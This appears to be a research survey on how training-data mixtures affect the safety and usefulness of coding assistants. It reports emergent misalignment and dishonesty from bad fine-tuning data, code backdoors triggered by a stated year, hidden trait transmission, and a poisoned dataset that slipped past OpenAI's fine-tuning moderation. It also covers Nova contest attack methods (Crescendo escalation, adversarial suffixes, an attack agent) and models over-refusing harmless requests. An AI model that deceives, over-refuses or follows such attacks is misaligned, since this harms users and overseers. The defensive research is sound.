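In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect with 6,000 insecure programs and with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. To explain it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features that researchers can often interpret. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and it was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

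Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad code reinforces acting as a malicious character because this makes bad code more probable. On this account, the model then takes on that character's other habits too. The researchers also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and bad advice misaligned it about as much as the ordinary version. A loss of refusals therefore can't be the whole explanation.

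Some of the effect may come from fine-tuning disrupting the model rather than giving it a malicious character. *Position* (2026), a critique of this line of research, reports on a model fine-tuned on a dataset of scatological preferences, which are odd but harmless. Of its coherent answers, 4.52% counted as misaligned, close to the 4.01% that an earlier study had reported after training on bad code. Researchers need this kind of comparison to tell the two explanations apart.

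Many models also don't develop emergent misalignment when trained on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned in both training runs, and three others did so in one run. The two models affected in both runs each have more than 200 billion parameters, so a developer who tests only a small model could miss a problem that appears in a large one.

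Checkpoints saved during training give some idea of how many examples it takes to produce broad misalignment. After eight updates, or about 1,000 examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 had already learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding behavior but showed no significant misalignment. Broad misalignment appeared only with further training. Stopping early limits how many bad examples the model is trained on, as a smaller dataset would, though the two are not quite equivalent.

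Schreiber and Goldstein recommend early stopping, which would be an odd remedy for a coding assistant because the model would keep nearly all of its new tendency to write vulnerable programs. Early stopping may also hide part of the problem, because Qwen3-235B stopped early behaved much like the fully trained version when the researchers used adversarial prompts.

### What share of bad data is enough?

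Estimates of how much bad data it takes to cause misalignment range from 1% to 75%, mainly because researchers have used different bad data, harmless data and tests. Wang and colleagues varied the share of insecure code in a dataset of 6,000 examples. Their models showed no misalignment when 25% of the code was insecure and mild misalignment when 75% was. Subtly wrong health advice caused misalignment when it made up 25% of the data. The models' internal feature linked to dubious characters became more active when just 5% of the data was bad, well below the share at which their answers showed anything unusual.

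In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added bad medical advice to ordinary instruction data, then measured whether models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure, for example when told to sell a faulty product. Adding just 1% lowered Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score by 25%, but Llama-3.1-8B's by only 8%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty at 1% to 5%, which becomes less severe as the share falls.

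These thresholds are not precise. On a second test used by Hu and colleagues, Llama was deceptive 25.7% of the time after training on clean data, 21.1% with 5% bad data, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. These ups and downs suggest a good deal of noise. Llama's coding score on HumanEval barely changed, from 62.8% with clean data to 64.6% with 20% bad data, so a developer who checked only coding performance would not have noticed a problem.

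The choice of test can matter more than the share of insecure code in the data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them the standard questions. With 90% insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. They then added an instruction to format each answer as a Python string, which made the conversation look more like the training data. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o's rate was 22.3% and GPT-4.1's was 31.2%. With 90%, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Some misalignment appeared when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

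Wang and colleagues found misalignment on ordinary questions when 75% of the data was insecure code, while Dubiński and colleagues found almost none at 90%. The harmless part of each mixture may explain the difference. Wang's team used secure code, so nothing in a request predicted whether its answer would be good or bad. Dubiński's team used ordinary conversations, so only the coding requests had bad answers. A model could fit that data by behaving badly only when a request looked like code, much as a model can learn to refuse any request containing the word "keylogger".

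Dilution was also a weak remedy in other experiments. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to give bad medical advice when a trigger was present. With the trigger, 22.8% of its answers to other questions were misaligned when the training data included no harmless examples, and 18.5% when it included the largest proportion tested. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.5%. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) instead diluted the bad training by combining a misaligned model's fine-tuned parameters with those of a harmless one. The broad misalignment disappeared before the specific harmful behaviour the model had been trained on, so a coding model could pass a test of its general behaviour and still write insecure code.

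Clean data seems to work better when it follows the insecure code than when it is mixed in. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Using correct health advice instead of secure code left 0.5% misaligned, but did less to stop the model writing insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues followed insecure code with 10,000 ordinary conversations, and GPT-4o's rate fell to 0.1% on the standard questions and 0.41% with the Python instruction. Both rates are far below the 22.3% they found after mixing, though the 0.41% shows that some of the effect survived.

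### Poisoning and model size

People can also add bad examples to a dataset on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger models resist it better. The researchers fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were bad.

One dataset contained answers to harmful requests hidden among passages from books. Another contained politically slanted answers instead. The third was designed to train a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off. It paired requests that gave the year as 2024 with secure web code, and requests that gave it as 2025 with code containing a cross-site scripting flaw.

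Larger models learned the harmful behaviour and the political slant more readily than smaller ones. The trend was similar for the code backdoor but was not statistically significant after the full five passes (p = 0.13). In Google's Gemma 2 family, larger versions were probably less susceptible, and leaving that family out made the backdoor trend significant too. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) had earlier found that 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a 3-billion-parameter model as in one with 770 million.

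Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from each example. If so, developers of much larger models can't assume that a share of bad data that was harmless in a small model will be harmless in theirs.

The researchers also tested commercial models. OpenAI's moderation system blocked their first attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o on harmful answers, but it allowed a dataset in which 98% of the examples were harmless and the rest combined harmful requests with a known jailbreak. GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful requests framed with that jailbreak before fine-tuning and 4% afterward.

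### Does the number or the share matter?

Bowen and colleagues varied the share of bad data from 0.5% to 2% in a set of 5,000 examples, which also varied the number of bad examples from 25 to 100. Wang and colleagues kept the total fixed too, so neither experiment separates the effect of the share from the effect of the number.

A rough calculation shows when each should matter. Suppose a dataset has $n_b$ bad examples, each of which pushes the model toward some bad behaviour by an average amount $a$, and $n_h$ harmless ones, each of which pushes it back by $c$. As long as training changes the model only a little, the total push is about

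$$a\,n_b - c\,n_h.$$

If the harmless examples don't affect the behaviour, $c$ is close to zero and only the number of bad examples matters. If they counteract it, the outcome depends on the share of bad examples. If $c$ is negative, as it seems to have been for Alpaca, adding harmless data makes the behaviour worse.

The experiments fit this picture fairly well. Passages from books don't teach a model to refuse, and mixing 100 harmful examples with 4,900 of them still made the model less safe. Refusals directly oppose compliance, and when Qi and colleagues added 0, 10, 50 and 100 safety examples to the same 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 91.8%, 72.1%, 26.4% and 23.0% respectively. The number of harmful examples stayed the same, so the safety examples must have caused the fall. Ordinary conversations did little to counter what GPT-4o had learned to do in coding contexts,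 and raising the share of insecure code in that mix from 20% to 90% hardly changed its behaviour.

A direct test would need three datasets: 100 bad examples in 5,000, 100 in 50,000, and 1,000 in 50,000. The first two have the same number of bad examples, while the first and third have the same share. Until someone runs this test on code, a small percentage of bad examples is weak evidence that a large dataset is safe. If 1% of 100,000 training programs are insecure, the model trains on 1,000 of them, ten times as many bad examples as Bowen's team used.

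### The limits of filtering

Examples that weaken a model's refusals are hard to find and delete, because the 100 harmless examples that undid so much safety training contained nothing a filter for harmful content would catch. In 2023, Qi and colleagues also submitted 100 openly harmful examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and its moderation flagged none of them.

Deleting the harmful part of an example may not help either. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic transcripts of an AI agent using software tools. In some steps the agent did harm, for instance by shutting down another agent's process or opening files without permission. Dixit then tested how often the model leaked confidential information in a simulated workplace.

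| Training transcripts | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| With harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same, harmful actions deleted | 24.6% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| ToolACE, a public dataset of tool use | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful actions from the transcripts made no measurable difference. Transcripts that were harmless from the start did less damage, which suggests that the instruction to write about a badly behaved agent had also affected the remaining steps. Dixit could not tell whether it had affected the word choice or the order of the actions. The result comes from one model, and each leaking rate was measured from many replies to a single prompt, so a different scenario might give different results. None of the fine-tuned models schemed in a separate set of tests.

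Misalignment caused by insecure code can also pass to other models through data with no visible meaning. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code until it was misaligned, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666, but models trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. Earlier experiments had found such hidden transmission when the model that wrote the data and the model trained on it shared the same starting model, which is common when developers use one version of a model to write training data for the next.

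None of these experiments tested synthetic secure-code data, and a vulnerable program that a model has repaired differs from a transcript with steps cut out. Still, the experiments give developers a reason to check where their training examples came from as well as what they contain.

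## How should the different kinds of data be mixed?

No single ratio of refusals, secure code and ordinary coding examples has clearly worked best in experiments so far. Developers do better to consider the mistakes their model still makes and the weight each kind of data carries in training, which can differ greatly from its share of the examples. Two teams in the Nova contest improved both safety and coding ability with mixtures they adjusted during the contest, but neither team's results isolate the effect of the mixture.

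### What gives an example its weight

Training software commonly divides the total SFT loss by the number of tokens. Every token then counts equally, so a long answer counts for more than a short one. Suppose a developer has 2,000 refusals of 25 tokens each and 8,000 coding answers of 400 tokens each. Refusals are a fifth of the examples but only 1.5% of the tokens in the loss (50,000 of 3,250,000).

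Answer length depends heavily on the source of the answers. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compared human answers to a set of general questions with answers from 12 language models. The human answers averaged 79 tokens and DeepSeek-V3's averaged 308, so a developer who replaced the human answers with DeepSeek-V3's would almost quadruple the number of answer tokens without adding an example.

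A developer can give refusals more weight by upsampling them. If the developer includes each refusal 16 times, refusals supply 800,000 of 4,000,000 tokens, or 20%. But they then make up 32,000 of the 40,000 examples, and one pass over the data takes four times as many updates at the same batch size. The model also trains repeatedly on the same 2,000 refusals, so it may memorise them.

Another way is to average the loss within each example first, and then across examples. If $\ell_{i,t}$ is the loss on token $t$ of example $i$, $n_i$ is the number of tokens in that example's answer and $N$ is the number of examples, the two averages are

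$$L_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i n_i}, \qquad L_{\text{example}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}.$$

The second formula gives every answer the same total weight, so refusals account for 20% of the weight without being repeated. Each token in a refusal weighs 16 times as much as a token in a coding answer, because the coding answers are 16 times as long.

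As a side effect, both methods change how much of the weight on first tokens belongs to refusals, which is shown in the last column of the table. This share matters because the opening words of an answer largely determine whether it will be a refusal. Every answer has exactly one first token, regardless of its length.

| Method | Refusals' share of examples | Share of total weight | Share of weight on first tokens |
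|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 20% | 1.5% | 20% |
| Average over tokens, each refusal included 16 times | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Average within each example first | 20% | 20% | 80% |

The last column matters most for requests that the model can't classify as harmful or harmless. If a fifth of the responses to such requests in the data were refusals, the model would minimise its loss by refusing 20% of them under the first method and 80% under the other two. A developer who notices that refusals make up only 1.5% of the tokens and corrects for it could therefore cause a lot of over-refusal. Refusals also have more effect than their share of tokens suggests, which may help explain why a few hundred of them changed the behaviour of small models so much.

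For secure-code data, averaging the loss over each example's tokens can give the security fix too little weight. A ten-token fix gets 10% of the example's weight in a 100-token program but 1% in a 1,000-token program. SafeCoder's joint training avoids this dilution by using masked losses.

Batch size can also affect the weights, because software often averages over one batch at a time. If each batch contains a single example, the two formulas give the same updates. Two developers with identical data can therefore unintentionally give refusals very different weights.

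### The Carnegie Mellon team's comparisons

Purpl3pwn3rs, Carnegie Mellon University's defending team in the Nova contest, built its training data from attacks on its own assistant (Naik, Xie and colleagues, *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*). The team took attackers' messages from the tournament logs and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write five variations of each, some moving to a related attack and others making the original request more complex. A stronger model then received each request with a written policy, worked out which rules applied and wrote a reply. The team fine-tuned Amazon's model on the reasoning and the reply without showing it the policy.

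One of the two policies covered malicious use, and allowed explanations of attacks and advice on defence but not working attack code or detailed instructions. The other covered secure coding, and listed practices such as keeping user input separate from database commands and closing files after use.

The table shows the team's results. Code utility is the score on short coding problems from Amazon. Refusal success is the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged safe when the team replayed attacks from the first two tournaments. The last column is the reduction in vulnerabilities, relative to the original model, on nearly 750 prompts designed to elicit 47 types of weakness.

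| Training data | Code utility | Refusal success | Reduction in vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.2 | 81.8% | – |
| First-tournament logs, malicious-use policy | 56.8 | 96.7% | 92.3% |
| Second-tournament logs, both policies | 69.6 | 96.3% | 98.3% |
| The same, but replies don't cite secure-coding practices | 68.8 | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| Logs from both tournaments, both policies, no citing | 64.4 | 97.6% | 98.7% |

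Code utility rose from 56.8 to 69.6 when the team added the secure-coding policy, but the team also switched to newer logs, so either change could have caused the rise. The size of the improvement over the original model is also uncertain. In the table, the version that scored 69.6 beats the original by 19 points. On another set of Amazon's coding problems, it solved 54.4%, compared with 48.4% for the original, a gain of 6 points.

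Vulnerabilities fell by 92.3% with the malicious-use policy alone, although it has no rules about secure code. The stronger model may have written safer programs than Amazon's model without being told to. Some of the fall could also come from refusals, because the team wrote the test prompts to elicit flawed programs.

The cleanest comparison in the table is between the two versions trained only on second-tournament logs. The team had noticed that its model told users which secure-coding practices it was following, and that attackers could then ask it to ignore those practices. The team added an instruction not to cite the practices in replies, and all the scores changed by less than a point. This gives a rough idea of how much scores may vary between similar training sets.

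Pooling the logs from both tournaments had larger effects, raising refusal success from 96.5% to 97.6% (about a third fewer unsafe replies) and lowering code utility from 68.8 to 64.4. Pooling both enlarged the dataset and changed its mix of attacks, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and mix. The refusal test may also favour the pooled version, because the test covers both tournaments and that version had trained on variations of attacks from both.

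Because the contest capped utility, this loss probably would not have lowered the team's score. Naik and colleagues still deployed the version trained only on second-tournament logs because they judged it the best balance of safety and usefulness.

### When more logs and more utility data made things worse

After the third tournament, Naik and colleagues fine-tuned the model on variations of the newest attacks, and its performance fell in every respect. They give no figures, but suspect that the model was overfitting or forgetting what it had learned. The model may also have had little to learn from the new data, because it already withstood about 90% of the attacks in it.

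Adding ordinary requests from Amazon's utility sets didn't help either. The team told the stronger model not to refuse these requests when writing the training answers, yet the fine-tuned model consistently did worse on the same utility sets. This is surprising because adding utility data is the usual way to prevent a loss of usefulness, but again the team reports no figures.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The team first trained the model on attacks from the third tournament, and its score on one set of coding problems dropped by 10%. They then balanced malicious and harmless requests and added every conversation that had produced vulnerable code, along with 848 utility prompts. The reward for the utility prompts depended on whether the model solved each problem and whether the earlier version had solved it. With these changes, the loss of utility was close to zero.

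So the problem in SFT may have come from the answers to the utility requests rather than the requests themselves. SFT trains the model to imitate even faulty answers, while the reinforcement learning reward depended on working code. The evidence is only suggestive, because the team changed several parts of the data between the two reinforcement learning runs.

### Splitting the work between two models

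Naik and colleagues expected that training a single model for every defence would make it less useful, so they trained a second copy of Amazon's model to repair the first one's code. A Virginia Tech team in the same contest also used specialist models. With separate models, training on refusal examples and training on code repairs change different parameters, but the user has to wait for both models to run.

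The repair model's 35,000 SFT examples were still a mixture of 32,000 vulnerable programs with fixes and 3,000 programs that were already secure, each with a short explanation of why it needed no repair. Without secure programs, the model might have learned to change everything it received, while too many might have led it to leave real weaknesses in place. The team made secure programs about 9% of the examples but doesn't compare that share with others.

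The team also worried about rare weaknesses, because attackers could target them specifically. It generated new examples by picking one to four weakness types at random, each with equal probability, and having a language model write a request likely to produce all of them in one program. Like upsampling, this makes rare types more common, but it also adds new programs instead of repeating the few existing examples. In the finished dataset, 56% of the examples contained more than one type of weakness.

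Balanced data did not guarantee good results on real attacks. After SFT, the repair model removed all detected vulnerabilities from 85.5% of test programs made in the same way as its training data. On programs from practice runs and the third tournament, the figure was only 46% to 57%, so testing on the team's own synthetic data had made the model look much better than it was. Reinforcement learning on harder examples raised the lower figures to between 84% and 89%.

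### AlquistCoder's 700,000 examples

AlquistCoder, the runner-up among the defenders, used a much larger and more varied collection. Kobza, Černý and colleagues, in *AlquistCoder*, describe about 500,000 synthetic examples and 200,000 from public datasets on general instructions, mathematics, coding and security. They divided the synthetic part into seven "task families":

| Task family | Examples | Kind of data |
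|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic coding | Contest-style problems with solutions | Utility |
| Question answering | Technical conversations of one to five turns | Utility |
| Conversational coding | Programs built or revised step by step | Utility |
| Mixed conversations | Harmless and problematic requests together | Utility and refusal |
| Malicious requests | Single requests, each with a refusal | Refusal |
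| Vulnerable code | Requests likely to lead to a weakness, answered with repaired code | Secure-code |
| User intention | Harmless, sensitive and malicious requests, some of them disguised | Utility and refusal |

For most families, the team drew up lists of topics, algorithms or weakness types, and combined items from them to vary the requests. The user-intention family drew on more than 700 topics, from sorting algorithms to spyware. The team removed near-duplicates and read 200 random examples from each dataset. In one set of coding conversations, the user never asked for code before the fifth message. The team rewrote the instructions for that set because a model could have learned the pattern by accident.

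The categories in the table overlap more than they seem to. Kobza and colleagues scanned all the code in the synthetic answers with CodeGuru, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet repair any vulnerable programs and discarded those it couldn't fix. The ordinary coding examples were therefore also examples of secure code, at least by CodeGuru's standards. A developer who filters and repairs data this way doesn't have to give up utility data to make room for secure-code data.

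The team made six passes over the 700,000 examples, or about 33,000 updates, and then did preference training (DPO) on 22,000 pairs of answers. It chose many of these pairs to correct mistakes the fine-tuned model was still making. The first row of the table shows results for the original model without the separate classifiers that screen requests and code. The other rows show results for the whole system, including those classifiers.

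| Version | Coding problems solved | Practical coding tasks | Security questions answered | Harmless requests refused after malicious ones | Secure code | Attacks that got vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.2% | 92.4% | 94.0% | 0% | 42.8% | 38.8% |
| After SFT | 57.2% | 88.4% | 87.2% | 26.0% | 73.6% | 17% |
| After DPO, first version | 56.9% | 95.5% | 93.8% | 36.5% | 90.0% | 10% |
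| After DPO, second version | 55.3% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 1.7% | 91.2% | 9.2% |

SFT greatly improved security and moderately improved performance on coding problems, but the system became less helpful in other ways. It refused 26% of harmless requests that followed malicious ones, even though the mixed conversations were meant to teach the model to answer them. The preference data had about 3% as many items as the SFT data, yet secure code rose by another 16 points in the first version, and the refusals almost disappeared in the second.

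One group of preference pairs targeted this kind of refusal, so it may have caused the improvement. But Kobza and colleagues don't say what changed between the two versions, and the request classifier could also have contributed. DPO is also a different training method from SFT, so these results don't show that 22,000 well-chosen SFT examples would have had the same effect.

The team also tested the final model with and without the classifiers on CyberSecEval, using that benchmark's own scanner. Without the classifiers, 92.6% of the Python programs the model wrote from instructions had no detected weakness, compared with 94.0% for the full system. The false refusal rate was 3.9% without the classifiers and 12.0% with them. The trained model therefore provided most of the system's security on this test, and the classifiers caused most of its over-refusal. It is also reassuring that this test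 used a different scanner, because CodeGuru had both checked the training data and graded the team's own security test.

The AlquistCoder results can't show which part of the mixture mattered, because Kobza and colleagues report no results with a family left out. They also don't break down the total of 700,000 examples by family, so readers can't tell how many refusals the model trained on.

Attack logs made the Carnegie Mellon model better at coding, perhaps because a dataset labelled "attacks" can contain a good deal of utility data. AlquistCoder's classifier passed 81% of attackers' messages from the tournaments as harmless. Kobza and colleagues considered this largely correct, because many of the messages asked for ordinary programs that are easy to write insecurely. Such messages are useful coding examples when paired with secure, working answers.

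### One source of answers or several?

Both teams used several language models to write their data, which can make a dataset more varied but may also mix different standards for what to refuse. Schaffelder and Gatt tested the effect on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on general questions with answers written by people, by one Llama model or by four models of similar size. They then had a language model grade replies to 1,120 harmful requests framed with known jailbreaks. The table shows the share of replies graded 4 or 5 for harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5.

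| Source of the training answers | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 38.0% | 14.1% |
| People | 54.5% | 48.4% |
| One small model | 66.3% | 64.1% |
| Four small models | 59.4% | 39.6% |
| One medium model | – | 21.9% |
| Four medium models | – | 28.8% |
| One large model | – | 30.1% |
| Four large models | – | 50.8% |

All the models became less safe after fine-tuning. Using answers from four source models instead of one reduced the loss of safety when the source models were small (about 7 to 10 billion parameters), but increased it when they were medium or large. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that larger models may each follow a more consistent safety policy, so mixing their answers would give the fine-tuned model conflicting signals. They didn't test this explanation.

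When the experiment used a single source, it was always a Llama model, like the model being trained, so adding sources also brought in other model families with different styles and answer lengths. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of diversity from the effects of these differences.

Training on human answers did the most harm on requests without a jailbreak. The 8-billion-parameter model gave seriously harmful replies to 1.3% of these requests before fine-tuning, at most 3.9% after training on synthetic answers, and 47.2% after training on human answers. However, these replies were often of poor quality, which would limit their use to an attacker.

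The training data included no code-specific data and no deliberate safety examples, so the percentages don't apply to a coding assistant. But a developer who changes the models that write the training answers has reason to test safety again, even if the requests and their proportions stay the same.

### Varying the share and the amount separately

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, come closer to the kind of experiment needed to study mixtures. They tested whether training on badly worded requests helps a model write correct code when users make mistakes or phrase things oddly. They took 30,087 ordinary coding examples from SafeCoder's data, without its security pairs. They kept the answers the same and altered the requests by adding typing errors, swapping in synonyms, changing the tense, or translating the text into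 another language and back.

They fine-tuned five small models, one of them at two levels of numerical precision, and tested them on HumanEval problems in their original and altered wording. The relative drop is the share of its original score that a model loses when the wording changes. The table shows averages across the six sets of results.

| Training | Original wording | Altered wording | Relative drop |
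|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Original requests | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Altered requests | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on the original requests. Altering the requests used for fine-tuning reduced the relative drop further, but it raised the share of altered problems the models solved by only half a percentage point. The rest of the apparent gain came from a lower score on the original wording. A model can look more robust on a relative measure just because it has become worse at the easier version of a task.

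The researchers then varied the share of altered requests from 0% to 100% while keeping the dataset size fixed. They judged 50% to 70% the best compromise, because lower shares made the models less robust and shares of 90% or more made them less accurate overall. The results did not change smoothly as the share rose, and they depended partly on which requests the researchers happened to alter.

Next, they fixed the share at 60% and varied the dataset from a quarter of its original size to three times that size. The smaller datasets made the models less accurate and less robust. Doubling the original size reduced the relative drop in four of the six cases, but tripling it usually brought no further benefit. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues suggest that the larger dataset diluted the useful alterations, but that seems unlikely because the share of altered requests stayed at 60%. The larger datasets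 reused the same 30,087 tasks, so the extra examples may have been redundant.

The larger datasets also meant more training updates, so even this comparison did not isolate the effect of size. The tests measured only whether the code worked, so a developer can't use the 50% to 70% range to decide how many secure-code examples or disguised malicious requests to include.

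## What happened when one team's dataset kept growing?

HokieTokie, the Virginia Tech team that defended in the Nova contest, fine-tuned Amazon's model on about 30,000 examples, then 84,000, and finally 117,000. On the team's standard single-turn tests, the two models trained on larger datasets helped fewer malicious users and wrote fewer vulnerable programs than the first. However, the model trained on 84,000 examples did worse than the first on four of six multi-turn measures, and it refused many harmless requests. The third model did much better on all of these, but the team had also made changes other than to the data.

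### What went into the dataset

*Data is All You Need (Almost)* (Zeng, Dabas and colleagues, 2025) lists 55,374 utility examples (47%), 45,239 secure-code examples (39%) and 16,695 refusal examples (14%) in its final dataset. The table groups the examples by where the requests came from. The secure-code rows add up to 36 fewer than the printed total.

| Kind of data | Origin of the requests | Examples |
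|---|---|---|
| Utility | Public coding datasets | 24,463 |
| Utility | Single coding requests, mostly synthetic | 16,299 |
| Utility | Synthetic coding conversations | 7,483 |
| Utility | Harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse | 7,129 |
| Secure-code | A list of known weaknesses | 8,671 |
| Secure-code | The team's own failures and tournament results | 1,938 |
| Secure-code | Automated attacks | 26,038 |
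| Secure-code | New dialogues that recombine attackers' tactics | 8,556 |
| Refusal | A list of attack techniques | 3,320 |
| Refusal | Tournament results | 336 |
| Refusal | Known jailbreak methods | 10,435 |
| Refusal | Gradual escalation and recombined tactics | 2,604 |

To make the basic secure-code examples, the team gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the name and definition of a weakness from CodeGuru's library, which has more than 100 categories, and asked for two short programs, one vulnerable and one secure, that differed only in the fix. Claude then saw the vulnerable program and wrote a request that might have led to it. A second version of the request openly asked for the insecure code. For the training answer, Claude assessed the security risks, explained its design and wrote the secure program.

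Like AlquistCoder's developers, the team scanned the programs in its secure-code and utility answers with CodeGuru and had Claude repair the vulnerable ones. Claude changed only the affected lines, and the team repeated the process until CodeGuru detected no vulnerabilities, which usually took a few rounds.

The refusal data began with 83 techniques from a MITRE catalogue of attacks on industrial control systems, such as suppressing a plant's alarms. That is an odd starting point for a general coding assistant, although the team also showed Claude sample requests about more ordinary malware. For each technique, Claude wrote a malicious request with a refusal, and a harmless request on the same topic with working code. Pairing similar requests this way should stop a model from refusing because of a single word.

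But some of the pairs may have taught the wrong distinction. In the paper's example, a request about carrying out a ransomware attack becomes harmless when the user asks "at an educational level" and wants to know how to reduce the risk. The team's samples of malicious requests also include educational cover stories, and education was not an excuse under the contest's guidelines. In training data that included both, the same justification would be followed by help in some examples and by a refusal in others.

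### The diversity filter

Thousands of synthetic requests about one weakness can easily become thousands of copies of the same request. The team showed Claude three to five random examples from the category each time, to vary the form of the new request. It then converted the request into a vector with an OpenAI embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, and compared it with the existing examples in its category. If $e$ is the new vector and $e_1, \dots, e_m$ are the existing ones, the team kept the request only if

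$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos(e, e_j) < 0.7.$$

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The team experimented and chose 0.7, a level at which people could reliably tell the requests apart.

Because the rule uses an average, it can let duplicates through. Suppose a category has 100 examples, and a new request exactly copies one of them but has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the other 99. Its average is 0.505, so it passes. The rule rejects requests close to the centre of their category but can miss a copy of a single example. Comparing each request with the most similar example in its category would have caught the copy.

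### Turning attacks into training data

Later, the team generated most of its new data by attacking its own models. In one method, an attacking model rewrote a malicious request three times, and GPT-4 scored the results from 1 to 10. The team kept the 1,435 prompts that scored 10. Another method searched for a string of 20 tokens that made a Llama model more likely to comply when added to a request. Examples with these strings make up a fifth of the refusal data. That seems like a lot, given that, as Sahai and colleagues explain, attackers in the contest had to write in English or readable code, and such strings are often neither.

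The team tested longer conversations with Crescendo, a published attack that starts with a harmless request and escalates over several turns. GPT-4o acted as the attacker and had up to five turns to lead the team's second model to a malicious goal. A version of the attack aimed at insecure code succeeded in 825 of 3,000 conversations (27.5%). The team also built an agent that chose a tactic, scanned the reply and revised its approach. It got working but vulnerable code from GPT-4o-mini in 78.6% of attempts, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 67.3% and from HokieTokie's model in 43.7%.

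The team also drew new data from conversations in the second tournament and later practice runs in which the model had written vulnerable code. Claude read these conversations and extracted 983 "skills", or small tactics, that the attackers had used, and the team sorted them into seven groups. For each lost conversation, the team had Claude write three new ones of up to three turns. Each new conversation combined an original skill with two from other groups, and the original weakness with three random ones. The assistant in these conversations answers with only secure code, but refuses when the attacker asks it to repeat or rename existing code.

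The later additions (escalation, the agent and the recombined tactics) supplied about 33,500 secure-code examples but only 2,604 refusals. They therefore mostly showed the model how to keep writing secure code under pressure from an attacker. That is useful when the attacker wants vulnerable code, but it gives the model little practice in noticing that a conversation has turned malicious.

### Three rounds of training

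The team trained its first model, T1, on synthetic data made from the lists of weaknesses and attack techniques. It then added T1's failures, with corrected answers, to the dataset for T2. Both models started from Amazon's original model. The team next applied preference training (DPO) to T2, then trained T3 on everything it had collected. The paper labels T1's data "30K", T2's "84K" and the DPO data "9K", which presumably refer to numbers of examples.

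All the SFT runs made three passes over the data in batches of four. T1 would therefore have received about 22,500 updates and T2 about 63,000, so the two differ in training length as well as in data. T1 is labeled version 15 and T2 version 56, and the team may have tried many datasets in between and kept the one that scored best.

Zeng and colleagues give the mix only for the final dataset, but we can roughly estimate T2's by removing the examples produced by methods the team introduced after T2. That leaves about 81,000 examples, close to the 84,000 on T2's label. About 68% of the remaining examples are utility data, 17% are refusals and 14% are secure code. If this estimate is roughly right, the last expansion also changed the mix, raising the share of secure-code data from 14% to 39% while the refusal share fell slightly.

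The table shows the main results. "Earlier failures" are conversations from tournaments and practice runs in which a previous model wrote vulnerable code. The over-refusal test uses conversations that contain malicious messages but end with a harmless request, and higher scores are better. The HumanEval score for the original model comes from Sahai and colleagues.

| Measure | Original | T1 (30K) | T2 (84K) | DPO | T3 |
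|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious compliance, single-turn | 77.0% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Malicious compliance, multi-turn, by code block | 91.5% | 45.7% | 62.7% | 61.0% | 34.0% |
| Malicious compliance, multi-turn, by judge | 72.0% | 39.0% | 35.6% | 36.4% | 21.0% |
| Vulnerability rate, single-turn | 27.8% | 14.4% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| Vulnerability rate, earlier failures, multi-turn | 42.2% | 46.6% | 57.8% | 55.6% | 22.2% |
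| Vulnerability rate, Crescendo, multi-turn | 37.0% | 34.1% | 28.4% | 37.0% | 11.4% |
| Over-refusal test | 98.3% | 71.1% | 59.3% | 76.3% | 96.6% |
| Amazon's coding problems | 48.2% | 50.8% | 63.8% | 66.2% | 65.0% |
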